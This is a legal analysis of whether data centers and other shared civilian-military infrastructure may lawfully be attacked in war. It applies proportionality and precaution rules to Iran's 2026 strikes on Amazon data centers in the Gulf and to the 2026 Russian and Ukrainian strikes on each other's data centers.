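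Russia says Ukraine's energy infrastructure is a legitimate military target and denies attacking civilian infrastructure, according to Arab News' *International Criminal Court issues arrest warrants for Russia's Shoigu and Gerasimov*. Russia is not a member of the International Criminal Court, but Ukraine had accepted the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory.

The warrants are accusations. Under the court's statute, the attacker must have known that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive compared with the "overall" military advantage anticipated. This standard is higher than the targeting rule in Additional Protocol I, so a commander can violate the protocol without committing this crime.

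### What a reasonable commander has to weigh

The ICTY committee proposed judging proportionality from the position of a "reasonable military commander". The tribunal's judges used a similar test in Galić (2003), a case about the siege of Sarajevo. They asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

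An attacker therefore cannot avoid responsibility by failing to find out what a target does. Suppose planners intend to bomb a data center that an army uses, and a map available to them shows that it also runs the region's ambulance dispatch. If they never look at the map, they still cannot claim that the resulting deaths were unforeseeable. The planners may have a good defense, however, if the operator secretly moved the dispatch system there the night before.

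There is no agreed formula for how many expected civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify. The committee gave two easy cases: an army cannot bomb a refugee camp just because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, but it can bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is plowing nearby. For cases in between, the committee admitted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh the same lives and military advantage differently. It also left open how much risk attackers must accept to their own forces to spare civilians.

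Lawyers also disagree about how far to count indirect effects, meaning harm that follows from the loss of a service. There is a strong case for counting them, because the death of a patient whose ventilator loses power is as serious as a death in the blast. If such deaths did not count, an attacker could ignore the most predictable result of bombing a power station. Just Security accepts that attackers must count such harm when it is foreseeable, but says the limits of this duty are unclear.

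Each further effect is harder to forecast because it depends on more decisions by other people. Whether a blackout kills hospital patients may depend on whether the hospital has bought fuel for its generators. Deaths from dirty water months later may also depend on sanctions and on how quickly the government repairs its pumps. A commander cannot forecast all of this precisely, but planners can often predict other people's decisions, so it would be wrong to ignore every effect that involves one. After Iraq in 1991, planners would find it difficult to say they had no idea that a long power failure could contaminate drinking water.

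Repeated attacks make the calculation harder. Suppose a hospital has fuel for three days. A strike that causes a one-day blackout may harm nobody there, but a second strike before the hospital can refuel may kill patients. Sedlák and Turaj say that although each attack is assessed separately under the law, commanders must consider how earlier damage changes the consequences of the next one. In the Kupreškić case of 2000, ICTY judges suggested that the cumulative effect of a series of doubtful attacks might make them unlawful. The ICTY committee was more cautious, saying that lawful attacks do not become a crime merely by being added together.

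Before attacking a data center, planners would need to know which services depend on it, how soon another site could provide them, and whether people would die or fall ill in the meantime. It is also disputed whether a loss of cloud services counts as civilian harm if it injures nobody. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers in 2026 drew public attention to this dispute.

### The dispute over the "dual-use" label

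In *The Dangerous Rise of "Dual-Use" Objects in War*, Hathaway, Khan and Revkin (2025) argue that the spread of the term "dual-use" has weakened the protection of civilians. They say the label has created a loose category between military objectives and civilian objects, containing things that civilians plainly need but armies feel free to attack. They think calling a school or an apartment building dual-use casts suspicion on it and makes people less reluctant to bomb it.

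They trace the practice to the 1991 attacks on Iraq's grid and bridges, and argue the United States did most to spread it. Their evidence includes a dataset of US strikes in Iraq and Syria from 2014 to 2018. In one 2017 case, a US-led coalition bombed a building near Raqqa in Syria that it called an intelligence headquarters and weapons store used exclusively by the Islamic State. Human Rights Watch found that the building, a former school, also housed displaced families, and documented at least 40 civilian deaths. The coalition first said it had harmed no civilians, but later admitted 40 deaths and called the building a "militant multifunctional center".

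Hathaway and colleagues want armies to collect better information about dual-use objects and states to clarify how indirect and cumulative harm should count. They also criticize attacks on objects that merely help to finance a war. That is a separate dispute, but it would matter if data centers were attacked for the revenue they earn.

One answer is that abolishing the label would change nothing, because it has no legal effect. According to Just Security, once an object makes an effective contribution to military action, it passes that part of the test regardless of how much civilians also use it. A power plant that supplies a command center therefore passes that part even if nearly all its electricity goes to civilians. The rules on proportionality and precautions protect those civilians instead. On this view, armies that bomb schools on weak evidence are breaking the existing rules, and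 the remedy is to enforce them.

The label also may not have caused the change in targeting. Allied planners listed German oil and transport among their targets in the Second World War, long before "dual-use" became common in discussions of air strikes. Hathaway and colleagues themselves accept that many objects now called dual-use have long been lawful targets, and that the term at least acknowledges their civilian use.

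But older drafts suggest that the law could have protected shared infrastructure better. In 1956 the ICRC proposed a list of military objectives that included installations providing energy "mainly for national defence". Additional Protocol I does not include the word "mainly", so a power station can make an effective contribution even if the military uses only a small share of its output. The proportionality rule is therefore very important for shared infrastructure, but it can protect civilians only if attackers count the harm caused by losing the service. This is why the proposal to clarify indirect effects seems more useful than a campaign against the word "dual-use".

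## Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers, March 2026

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain, when it struck nearby. Analysts generally describe these as the first deliberate attacks on commercial data centers during a war. The sites served banks, payment firms and delivery apps, and there is no public evidence that any army used them. Iran claimed that they supported its enemies' military operations. The legal argument is therefore about how much an attacker must know before bombing such a building, and which losses count as civilian harm.

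### Damage and lost data

By March 3 Amazon had confirmed that drones "directly struck" two of its facilities in the UAE, according to Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The National (2026) reported that the strikes damaged the structures and cut the power, and that water from the firefighting caused further damage.

The intended target in Bahrain is less clear. Just Security could not tell whether the drone narrowly missed the data center or was aimed at something else. If Iran was aiming at a lawful target next door, the damage to the data center was incidental harm, which Iran had to weigh under the rule of proportionality in attack. If Iran was aiming at the data center, it needed grounds to treat the building as a military objective.

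Accounts also differ on the time of day. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defense institute, says the drones hit the Emirati sites before sunrise. But an AWS status message that 404 Media quoted put one of the strikes at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, late afternoon in Dubai. The hour matters because it affects how many employees were likely to be inside, which an attacker would have to consider.

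Each AWS region has at least three availability zones, which are clusters of buildings. The zones are far enough apart that one accident should not disable them all, and AWS designs each region to survive the loss of one. According to Tom's Hardware, the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Three large Emirati banks reported disruptions, as did the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan and the ride and delivery app Careem. The data company Snowflake warned that customers in the region might be unable to sign in or manage their data.

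The Financial Times reported another drone strike on an Amazon data center in Bahrain on April 1, according to Georgia Tech. A second Bahraini zone failed that month, which took the whole region offline. Iranian state media also claimed an attack on an Oracle data center in Dubai on April 2, though this is weaker evidence than a company's report of its own losses. At the end of April, AWS still listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*.

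On September 15, Amazon said it could not restore data and other resources held only in its Bahrain region or only in one of the three Emirati zones (Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026)). Amazon began advising customers to leave Bahrain after the first zone failed in March, and most did so before the second failed, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Amazon has not said publicly which customers suffered permanent losses or what they lost.

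### Iran's reasons and its lists of targets

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) claimed responsibility for the strikes, but published accounts of its reasons differ. Just Security quotes state television as saying the aim was "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities. The Intercept says the aim was to "highlight" that role, which suggests that Iran thought it already knew what the role was. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick et al., 2026) reports a more specific justification, that the US military had used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations. Only this last claim, if true, describes a military objective.

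On March 11, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of about 30 sites that it called "enemy technology infrastructure" (Desmarais, *‘Enemy technology infrastructure’*, 2026). The list included offices linked to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir in Israel and the Gulf. Tasnim said that as the war expanded, "the scope of Iran's legitimate targets gradually widens" (Adnkronos, *From Amazon to Microsoft, US Big Tech in Tehran’s crosshairs*, 2026). On March 31, the IRGC named 18 American companies, including Apple and Meta, which it accused of helping to plan and monitor US strikes (Capacity, *Iran’s IRGC lists US tech firms as ‘potential targets’*, 2026).

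Neither list identifies military objectives. If a company processes intelligence for the Pentagon in Virginia, its sales office in Dubai remains a civilian object, even in a wider war. The lists suggest that Iran was choosing targets partly by who owned them, but both appeared after the March 1 strikes, so they cannot prove how Iran chose the first two sites.

RUSI thinks Iran deliberately targeted the Emirati data centers. It suggests Iran may have wanted to frighten foreign investors, disrupt daily life, warn companies that work with the US military, and perhaps learn something about what the sites did. Georgia Tech adds that Iran may have hit them because data centers are large and fragile and have no air defenses of their own. Frightening investors is not a military advantage, but that motive would not make the attack unlawful if the sites were in fact supporting military operations and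 the strikes met the other targeting rules. Iran's motives matter mainly as evidence of whether it had identified any such support.

### Striking a third country

Iran had to justify both using force against the Emirates and Bahrain and its choice of targets there. If the American and Israeli attack on Iran was unlawful, as most scholars thought, Iran could defend itself against the United States and Israel, but that did not automatically entitle it to bomb their Gulf partners.

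Iran's best argument would rely on the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, which covers a state that lets another state use its territory to attack a third. Iran would have to show that US forces had attacked it from Emirati or Bahraini soil with the host government's permission. Hosting an American base would not be enough. Even then, the strikes would have to be proportionate as self-defense, and destroying a bank's servers seems unlikely to stop American air raids unless the same building was also being used to direct them.

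The customary rules on targeting applied because Iran started an armed conflict with both countries by bombing them, as Just Security notes.

The problem could extend well beyond the Gulf, because an army can rent computing in a country that has no part in its war, and its enemy may then want to bomb that country. *Clouds of war* (2026), an analysis from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, warns that such strikes could spread a war to more countries.

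### Whether an army was using the sites

To be a lawful target, the building that Iran attacked must itself have been serving military operations, or there must have been good evidence that it was going to. Storing and processing military intelligence, supporting operational planning, and powering military AI systems would all qualify, according to Just Security. Storing personnel records for civilian officials such as park rangers would not. Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international law scholar, told The Intercept that a site may also be targetable while engineers there are fine-tuning a model the military is using in its operations.

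According to Just Security, this threshold is fairly low, and more depends on the requirement that an attack offer a definite military advantage. If US forces in the region had been relying on one of the Gulf sites, attacking it would have met that requirement too.

Amazon's work for the Pentagon is not enough to make a particular Amazon data center a lawful target. Amazon shares the $9 billion Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract with Microsoft, Google and Oracle, but the contract does not show where Amazon does the military work. The Intercept reports that Amazon runs cloud regions for the Pentagon alone, at undisclosed locations. Kalpouzos considers a data center that supports this contract targetable, and he is surely right about a site devoted to it. But the same reasoning does not apply to every other building that Amazon owns.

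There are also reasons to doubt that the Pentagon used the Gulf sites. It requires cloud contractors to keep its data inside the United States, unless the servers are on US military premises or an authorized official approves another location. The Gulf sites were not on US bases, and Just Security says it knows of no such approval. US forces reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude during the war, but according to Georgia Tech, military requests to Claude usually go to an Amazon cloud for secret government data, not to an ordinary commercial region.

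None of this rules out military use. An official could have approved an exception in secret, and armed forces have an incentive to run AI systems close to the fighting to avoid delays. Israel reportedly stored intercepted phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands, so armies sometimes keep sensitive material in foreign commercial data centers. The Emirati and Bahraini armed forces could also have been customers, and once Iran was fighting those countries, their use would have counted as enemy military use too. But an attacker needs information about the particular building, and these are only possibilities.

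### Bombing to find out, and acting in doubt

If Iran did bomb the sites to identify their role, it broke the law whatever that role was, because verification has to come before the attack, as Buzatu (2026) points out in *Bombing Clouds*. Otherwise, an army could lawfully bomb any civilian building to see whether the enemy reacted. Such an attack could still provide useful military information, for example if American drones lost contact with their operators an hour after a data center burned down.

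If Iran's aim was to "highlight" the sites' role, it might have verified their use beforehand, but publicity is not a military advantage. Iran would still have to show that destroying the sites would hinder its enemies' operations.

Just Security considers it more likely that Iran attacked because the United States or others might have been using the sites. The attack's legality then depends on how the law treats doubt. Under the US military manual, commanders are to presume that an object is protected unless the available information indicates that it is a military objective. They don't need certainty, which is rare in war. According to Just Security, the required confidence falls between speculation and certainty, depending on factors that include the value of the target, the chance of success and the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong.

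Iran could probably have treated a data center as a military objective if it had intercepted traffic showing that an American targeting unit sent requests to that building during every raid, though it would still have had to consider civilian harm. Knowing only that the building was Amazon's and that the Pentagon was an Amazon customer would not have been enough. RUSI considers it "highly unlikely" that Iran knew whether the United States or Israel used these sites for military work. If Iran did not know, it should have presumed them civilian. Later proof that the servers were doing American military work would show that the building was a military objective, but not that Iran had taken the required steps to verify this before attacking.

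If doubt about a data center's use always protects it from attack, an army could shield its computers by renting space from a large cloud provider. Cloud companies do not publish their customers' locations, and their software can move work between buildings. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that even the providers may not know what a particular site supports.

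Buzatu says it would be wrong to ignore real military support just because civilians share the machines, but also wrong to treat a whole data center as military just because it might provide such support. The presumption seems a fair way to balance these concerns. It protects a shared site only until the attacker has good evidence of military use, which may come from intercepted signals, informants or access to the network. Without the presumption, companies that keep secrets for ordinary commercial reasons would expose all their customers to attack. The army that chose a shared site also has a duty to protect civilians from the consequences.

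### One building with two kinds of customer

If US forces were using one of the Emirati data centers and Iran knew it, the building would be a military objective. Banks and shops might still be using most of its servers, though, and lawyers disagree about whether destroying those servers counts as civilian harm.

According to the United States and Israel, a building where an army rents 50 of the 1,000 server racks is a single military objective, at least if the attacker cannot hit one part without damaging the rest. On this view, the attacker need not count damage to the other 950 racks in the proportionality assessment or look for a method that spares them. It must still count harm to the technicians inside and people living nearby, and any damage to neighboring buildings.

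In the ICRC's view, the building is still a lawful target, but the attacker must include damage to the 950 racks in the proportionality assessment, at least where it can identify them as civilian. If the army's servers are all in one wing and a smaller bomb could destroy only that wing, the attacker must use the smaller bomb when feasible. It must also consider a cyber operation that would cut off the army's access without interrupting service to other customers.

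The American and Israeli view has some support in the text of the proportionality rule, which covers damage to "civilian objects". If the whole building is a single military object, its parts are not civilian objects. This view is also easier to apply, because commanders seldom know which rack belongs to whom. Oddly, though, it means that the 950 racks don't count when they are inside the building, but would all count if the same blast destroyed them in a separate building across the road. The shop and the bank lose as much in either case, so the ICRC's view fits the purpose of the rule better.

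The choice between the two views matters less when the strike endangers people. If a hospital depends on some of the 950 racks and patients will foreseeably die when they fail, those deaths count under both views. The views differ most over expensive civilian equipment whose loss injures nobody, and much of what Amazon's customers lost may be equipment of this kind.

*AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, a legal analysis by Moffet and Travers of Queen's University Belfast, argues that bombing a shared data center may be indiscriminate even if an army is using it, because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers. The argument rests partly on a Tallinn Manual rule about cyberattacks on mainly civilian systems. Under that rule, an attacker that could hit separate military servers may not treat the whole system as one target. The rule is hard to extend to bombs because it assumes that the attacker had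 a more precise option.

The inability to separate military from civilian users should not be enough to forbid an attack, because that rule would prevent armies from ever bombing a power station that supplied both. Concern for civilian users is better handled under the rules on precautions and proportionality. An attacker that could have used a cyber operation instead may have broken the duty to choose the less harmful method.

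### Which cloud losses count

People in the Emirates who could not order food or open a banking app were inconvenienced, and inconvenience does not count in the proportionality assessment. According to Just Security, a loss of banking access would count only if it led to physical harm, such as severe hunger among people who could not buy food.

A long loss of service is harder to classify. Suppose nobody is hurt and nothing outside the building is broken, but a payment company's computers in another city are useless for two months because the software they depend on was in the burned building. According to Just Security, it is unsettled whether such a loss of function is harm that an attacker must weigh.

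States disagree on the related question of whether a cyber operation that disables a computer without physically damaging it is an "attack". Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, found that 24 states had addressed the meaning of "attack" in their published positions. Twelve leaned toward including at least some operations that cause no physical damage, six required physical effects or something equivalent, and six had not taken a clear position. One of the twelve counts equipment as attacked once it stops providing its service, even temporarily.

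This does not settle the matter for drone strikes, which are obviously attacks. But a government that counts a computer disabled by hackers as damaged would find it hard to say that the payment company's computers are undamaged when a bomb disables them. It could still exclude a short outage as mere inconvenience.

#### Lost data

The data that Amazon could not restore also raises the disputed question of whether data is an "object". Biggio and Kastelic found that seven states treat civilian data as an object, two (Israel and Denmark) do not, and two want further study. Most states have not stated a position.

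The main argument against treating data as an object is that "object" ordinarily means something visible and tangible. The ICRC replies that excluding essential civilian data, such as medical files, tax records and bank accounts, would leave a serious gap in protection.

A bomb that burns a land registry's paper deeds damages civilian objects. If the deeds exist only on a data center server, the server may be worth a few thousand dollars, but the records may be the only proof of who owns a city's homes. An assessment that includes the server but not the records leaves out nearly all of the loss.

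Together, the whole-building view and the narrow view of data could mean that none of the servers and data Amazon's customers lost in a building also used by an army counted as civilian harm. Under the ICRC's approach, both the servers and the essential civilian data would count. But even Israel and Denmark accept that an operation against data may be an attack if it will foreseeably harm people or physical objects. Wiping a hospital's allergy records could therefore be an attack, because patients might receive the wrong drug.

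If data counts as an object, military data could also be a military objective in its own right. Biggio and Kastelic point out that an attacker may then have to delete that data instead of bombing the building, if deletion would bring a similar advantage with less danger to civilians.

#### Medical services, water and what Iran could foresee

Moffet and Travers list services that may depend on commercial data centers, including hospitals, transport, electricity and desalinated drinking water. A hospital that cannot open its patient records may give the wrong medicine or postpone urgent surgery, and the resulting deaths and injuries count if the attacker could foresee them. Public accounts of the Gulf outages mostly describe failed payments, deliveries and banking, and do not establish that anyone died because a cloud service stopped.

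Iran could not easily have predicted which services would fail. Just Security notes that information about what a particular data center hosts is seldom available. But Iran could have foreseen some of the consequences. AWS publicly explains how its zones back each other up, so an attacker that disables two zones in a three-zone region can expect outages that it would not expect from disabling one.

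An attacker also learns from earlier attacks. Before March 1, nobody had seen how drone strikes would affect a commercial cloud region. By April, AWS had published a month of status reports and urged its customers in Bahrain to leave, and news organizations had named the banks and companies affected. An Iranian planner could therefore have expected another strike there to disrupt fewer customers, but the remaining customers were more likely to be ones that could not easily move. Laws requiring certain data to stay in the country may have prevented some of them from copying it abroad.

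In September, Amazon announced that the strikes had caused permanent losses. Future attackers will therefore find it much harder to claim that they expected only a brief outage, although the losses do not prove that Iran expected them in March.

### How backup copies change the balance

If an army keeps the same intelligence files at three sites, destroying one may only delay the army while it switches to another. Just Security concludes that the strike still offers a small but definite military advantage. UNIDIR says an attacker must assess the advantage independently of any backup arrangements.

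The two positions are compatible if backups affect how much civilian harm the building's destruction can justify, but not whether the building is a military objective. UNIDIR's statement concerns the definition of a military objective. Ignoring backups when assessing proportionality would make little sense, because the attacker could then count the full value of destroying files that the enemy still had.

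Backups do not always protect soldiers and civilians equally:

- Suppose the army and the civilian customers all have copies elsewhere. The strike then achieves little and harms few people, so the result depends on details such as how long each needs to switch.
- Suppose the army has copies abroad, but local law has kept a hospital from making any. The strike costs the army an hour and the hospital its records. It would probably be disproportionate if patients were likely to die.
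- Suppose the civilian customers have moved, while the army needs the processors on that site to run a targeting system without delay. The military advantage is large and the remaining civilian harm is small, so the strike is much easier to justify.

An attacker that plans to hit several sites together, so that none can take over from the others, can claim the larger military advantage of disabling the whole system but must also count the larger civilian harm. It cannot dismiss the civilian losses at one site by pointing to backups it plans to destroy the next day. In the Emirates, the strikes disabled two zones at once. If Iran planned that result, it could not discount the civilian harm on the ground that AWS can survive the loss of one zone.

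### Four verdicts on the Gulf strikes

Moffet and Travers judge the Iranian strikes most harshly, calling them "likely war crimes". They find no sign that the sites were used, or were going to be used, for military work. This supports a finding that the strikes were unlawful, but a war crime usually also requires proof of the attacker's state of mind. A prosecutor would need to show that those who ordered the strikes intended to hit civilian objects, and to answer Iran's claim that it thought the sites were military. A case would also be difficult to bring because Iran, the Emirates and Bahrain are not members of the International Criminal Court. The court would need the Emirates or Bahrain to accept its jurisdiction, as Ukraine did, or a referral by the Security Council.

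Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute thinks it very likely that the infrastructure was purely civilian and that attacking it was therefore unlawful, according to Desmarais's *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war*. Just Security also considers the strikes unlawful if the sites had no present or planned military use, but says a definitive judgment is impossible on the public facts. If an army was using the sites, the strikes' legality would also depend on what Iran knew about that use and what civilian harm it expected.

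Boulanin's conclusion seems the best supported for the two Emirati sites. Just Security is right that nobody can assess proportionality without knowing what was on the servers. But Iran had to have good information before it attacked, and neither its public statements nor independent reporting shows that it did. Secret Iranian intelligence could change this conclusion. The Bahrain strike of March 1 is harder to judge because Iran's intended target is unclear.

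SMEX, a digital rights group based in Lebanon, takes the broadest position, arguing that data centers "should not be considered lawful targets" at all. This cannot be right as a description of current law, because a data center that only runs an army's missile defenses is plainly a military objective. SMEX also urges governments and companies to take precautions so that data centers "do not become lawful targets", which concedes that they can. Its claim is better read as a proposal for a new rule, or as a warning to keep armies out of civilian data centers. A complete ban would encourage armies to move their command systems into data centers, where the enemy could not lawfully attack them, while a ban limited to civilian sites would mostly repeat existing law.

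### The strikes in Tehran

US and Israeli forces also reportedly bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5, one of which was reportedly linked to the IRGC, according to SMEX. That data center would be a much clearer military objective than a commercial site in Dubai if the IRGC was using it to direct operations. If an IRGC company only owned the building, that would be no better evidence of a military objective than Amazon's ownership was in the Gulf. Moffet and Travers think too little is known to judge these strikes.

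A missile struck Bank Sepah, a state-owned Iranian bank, in the early hours of March 11. US or Israeli forces apparently fired it, but no state is known to have claimed the strike. The Jerusalem Post called the target the bank's data center. Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* called it a "digital security center", while IranWire's *Missile Strike Hits Bank Sepah Branch in Tehran, IRGC Warns of Retaliation* (2026) called it a branch. An Iranian news agency called it an administrative building, according to CGTN's *Iran says it will target US-Israeli economic, banking interests in region* (2026). Iranian media said the strike killed an unspecified number of staff (AFP's *Iran military says will hit US, Israeli economic targets in region* (2026)).

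Bank Sepah pays the salaries of much of Iran's military, and Iran International reported that it was processing them when the missile hit. An attacker could argue that unpaid soldiers may fight less well or desert, but the link to military action is weak. A late salary does not stop a missile crew from firing that night, and the bank might find another way to pay. Lower morale or general pressure on the government would not count as a military advantage. The attacker's case would be stronger if the building was also used for military communications or to buy weapons parts, but no public evidence shows that it was.

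The attacker also had to consider the bank's employees and ordinary customers. The employees were civilians, so their deaths count as civilian harm under every interpretation of the law. The customers' loss of online banking is harder to attribute to the missile, because an apparent cyberattack had disrupted the bank's services the day before.

Iran's military responded that its enemies had given it "free rein" to attack American and Israeli banks and economic centers in the region, and told people to stay at least a kilometer away from banks. The warning might have saved lives, but neither it nor the strike on Bank Sepah, even if that strike was unlawful, made the banks military objectives. Iran could try to call its response a reprisal, since Additional Protocol I's ban on reprisals against civilian objects does not bind it. But a reprisal must be directed at the state that broke the law,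 and an American bank's office in Dubai is on Emirati territory. There is no public evidence that the Emirates were involved in the strike in Tehran.

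## Attacks on data centers in Russia and Ukraine, autumn 2026

In September 2026 Russia stepped up its strikes on data centers and internet providers in Ukraine. In October Ukraine began striking data centers in Russia, starting with one that housed two of the three supercomputers on which the Russian technology company Yandex trained its AI models. Each government said the other's armed forces used such sites, and Ukraine also said it was retaliating in kind. A data center can be a lawful target if the armed forces use that particular building, but retaliation does not make it one.

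Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the UN General Assembly condemned the invasion as aggression, so Ukraine may use force on Russian territory as far as self-defense requires, but Russia has no such right. Most of the legal argument concerns targeting, and the targeting rules of Additional Protocol I bind both states equally because both are parties to it.

### From Kyiv to Saratov

On September 23 a Russian attack destroyed a Kyiv data center belonging to the hosting company MiroHost, whose staff were in a shelter elsewhere. According to a *Scientific American* report translated by Interfax-Ukraine (2026), only about one customer in 20 was affected, because the company had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Other strikes on Kyiv late that month disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest*.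 Russia's defense ministry called its campaign a "digital detox", the Bulgarian site Taralej reported.

The first major attack on a Russian data center came on October 8, when drones started a fire at Yandex's site in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow. Yandex suspended operations there, and tens of thousands of servers went offline (Cyprus Mail's *Drones hit Yandex site in first major attack on Russian data hub* (2026)). The next day, drones disabled several modules of a Yandex data center in the Kaluga region. Yandex reported no injuries at the site, but drones injured nine people elsewhere in the region that night, according to the Kyiv Independent. A third Yandex site, in Vladimir, was attacked on October 11.

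On October 14, Ukrainian drones attacked a data center in the Saratov region belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. A bank executive said services were unaffected, according to Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*, a Romanian account of a Politico article. Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?* describes the site as still under construction, which would explain the lack of disruption.

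On October 18 Ukraine struck a site near St. Petersburg that belongs to VK, the owner of Russia's largest social network. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian social media giant VK faces disruptions after data center drone strike*, reports that VK denied any effect on its services, while an independent monitor recorded a drop in VK's connectivity to 56 percent of normal. It was unclear whether the strike caused the drop. The October attacks reached six regions and also affected a Federal Tax Service site, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions*. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026) reports that in October Ukraine hit six of the 12 large data centers belonging to Yandex, VK and Sberbank.

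Russia also kept attacking. Its defense ministry said in a later statement, reported by the newspaper Kommersant, that drones had hit the server rooms of MKM Telecom, a Ukrainian data center operator, along with electrical substations and an oil refinery.

### What civilians lost

The Russian outages also affected organizations other than Yandex and Yandex users abroad. Russian Railways, the football club Spartak Moscow and a real estate site reported technical problems on October 8, and a state bus company near Moscow could not sell tickets online (NDTV's *Drone Strike Hits Major Data Centre Owned By Leading Russian AI Company*). People in Armenia, Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Serbia complained that they could not order taxis through Yandex's app, according to LB.ua.

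Kurir's *PUTINOV VELIKI PLAN DOŽIVEO TEŽAK UDARAC!*, a Serbian account of reporting by The Moscow Times, says the sites hit in October made up about 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity and that full repairs could take six months. Yandex said it had restored access to about 97 percent of the customer data in its affected cloud services and had permanently lost the rest. As with Amazon's losses in the Gulf, lawyers would disagree about whether the lost data counts as damage to civilian objects.

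Most of the disruption was inconvenience, which does not count in the proportionality assessment, but there may have been exceptions. DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026), an analysis from a research group at Aalto University and Oxford, lists glucose monitors among the devices affected by the outages. If a monitor's alarm fails, a person with diabetes who relies on it may not notice a dangerous fall in blood sugar. It is not clear whether anyone was hurt in this way, or whether Ukraine could have known before the first strike which medical devices depended on Yandex. Ukraine had a better chance of knowing before later strikes, because the failures had become public by then.

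Vladimir reportedly also lost power, heat and water. If the attack caused those losses, planners had to count any illness or injury they could foresee, which might include harm to old people in unheated flats during a Russian autumn. The same would apply if the drones accidentally damaged a substation or heating plant on their way to the data center, provided the risk was foreseeable.

After the Sasovo fire, Yandex told cloud customers that one zone had power problems and recommended using the others. Ukraine then struck two more Yandex sites within three days. Each strike left customers with fewer places to move their services, so the planners of the third strike had to expect more civilian disruption than the planners of the first, even if the buildings were identical.

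### Did the armies use the sites?

In public, neither government has shown that an army was using the particular buildings it attacked.

The Ukrainian news site LB.ua says that Russian data centers coordinate military supplies, process intelligence and carry communications. That is plausible for some of them, but the article does not connect any of this work to Sasovo, Kaluga or Vladimir.

Russia has justified its strikes in more detail, but no more convincingly. According to the pro-government outlet Life.ru, the defense ministry said that a Kyiv data center called Bi-mobile had supported the information systems of Ukraine's armed forces. It said the strike on MKM Telecom was meant to disrupt Ukrainian military logistics and communications. If either site did this work, it was a military objective, and Russia had to weigh the harm to the site's civilian customers. An internet provider that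 carries orders to air defense crews could also be a military objective. But the ministry published no proof, and cutting off 100,000 households is not a military advantage.

Ukraine's army relies on commercial computing. RUSI notes that Delta, the system Ukrainian commanders use to follow the battlefield, runs on the public cloud. Russia cannot tell from this which building to bomb, or even which country the building is in. DIESL says Ukraine moved critical government and banking systems abroad in 2022, so Russia has less reason to assume that a given Kyiv hosting company does military work.

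#### One owner, several sites

Ukraine faced a similar problem of evidence when its drones struck two warehouses of Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, on July 18, killing eight employees. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the warehouses supplied "sanctioned components for drone production and navigation equipment". Russians who oppose the war were also divided over the strikes. Meduza's *A legitimate target or a war crime?* quotes the editor of the exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe, who called the company's logistics centers "legitimate targets".

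The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* applies the usual rule that each site needs its own evidence, whoever owns it. It contrasts the Wildberries warehouses with an air defense network, whose parts an attacker may sometimes assess together because they perform one military function.

By the same argument, proof that the Russian army rented servers at Yandex's Sasovo data center would not make the company's Kaluga data center a military objective. But if the army ran one command system across all three Yandex sites, so that any of them could take over when another failed, the sites would share a military function as well as an owner. Ukraine would then have a good case for treating all three as military objectives. It would need evidence that the army had set up the system this way, since commercial customers also use several sites to protect against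 failures.

The Sasovo data center stands on the grounds of Sasta, a machine-tool plant. The company says Russia's defense industry uses its equipment, and Britain has had it under sanctions since 2024. Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* did not establish whether the drones were aimed at the plant, the data center or both. If Ukraine was aiming at the plant and the plant was making machines for arms factories, the burned servers were incidental damage. This explanation does not apply to the attacks in Kaluga and Vladimir, though, and Zelensky linked the Sasovo strike to Russian attacks on data centers.

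#### State control of private computers

Russian decrees could give Ukraine another argument. In August President Vladimir Putin gave the state power to take over critically important infrastructure that its owners had protected poorly against drones. After the October strikes he ordered private data centers to set aside 10 percent of their capacity for Russian information services. TechRadar reports that owners may keep using the reserve but must hand it over within 24 hours if a government commission tells them to.

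The reserve does not show that every private data center in Russia is now a military objective by its purpose, since it could just as well go to a pensions website. An order assigning part of a particular site to the army would be much better evidence. Ukraine could then attack before the army had moved in, subject to the other rules.

#### Propaganda bots

Zelensky also said the strikes had made social media less toxic by disrupting Russian bots, automated accounts that spread propaganda. LB.ua cites Ukrainian analysts who recorded less activity from networks that post against mobilization and call for Zelensky to resign. Independent researchers found no direct evidence that the attacks had disrupted Russian disinformation campaigns, according to EuroZprávy.cz's *Je to ještě legitimní cíl?*, a Czech account of the Politico article.

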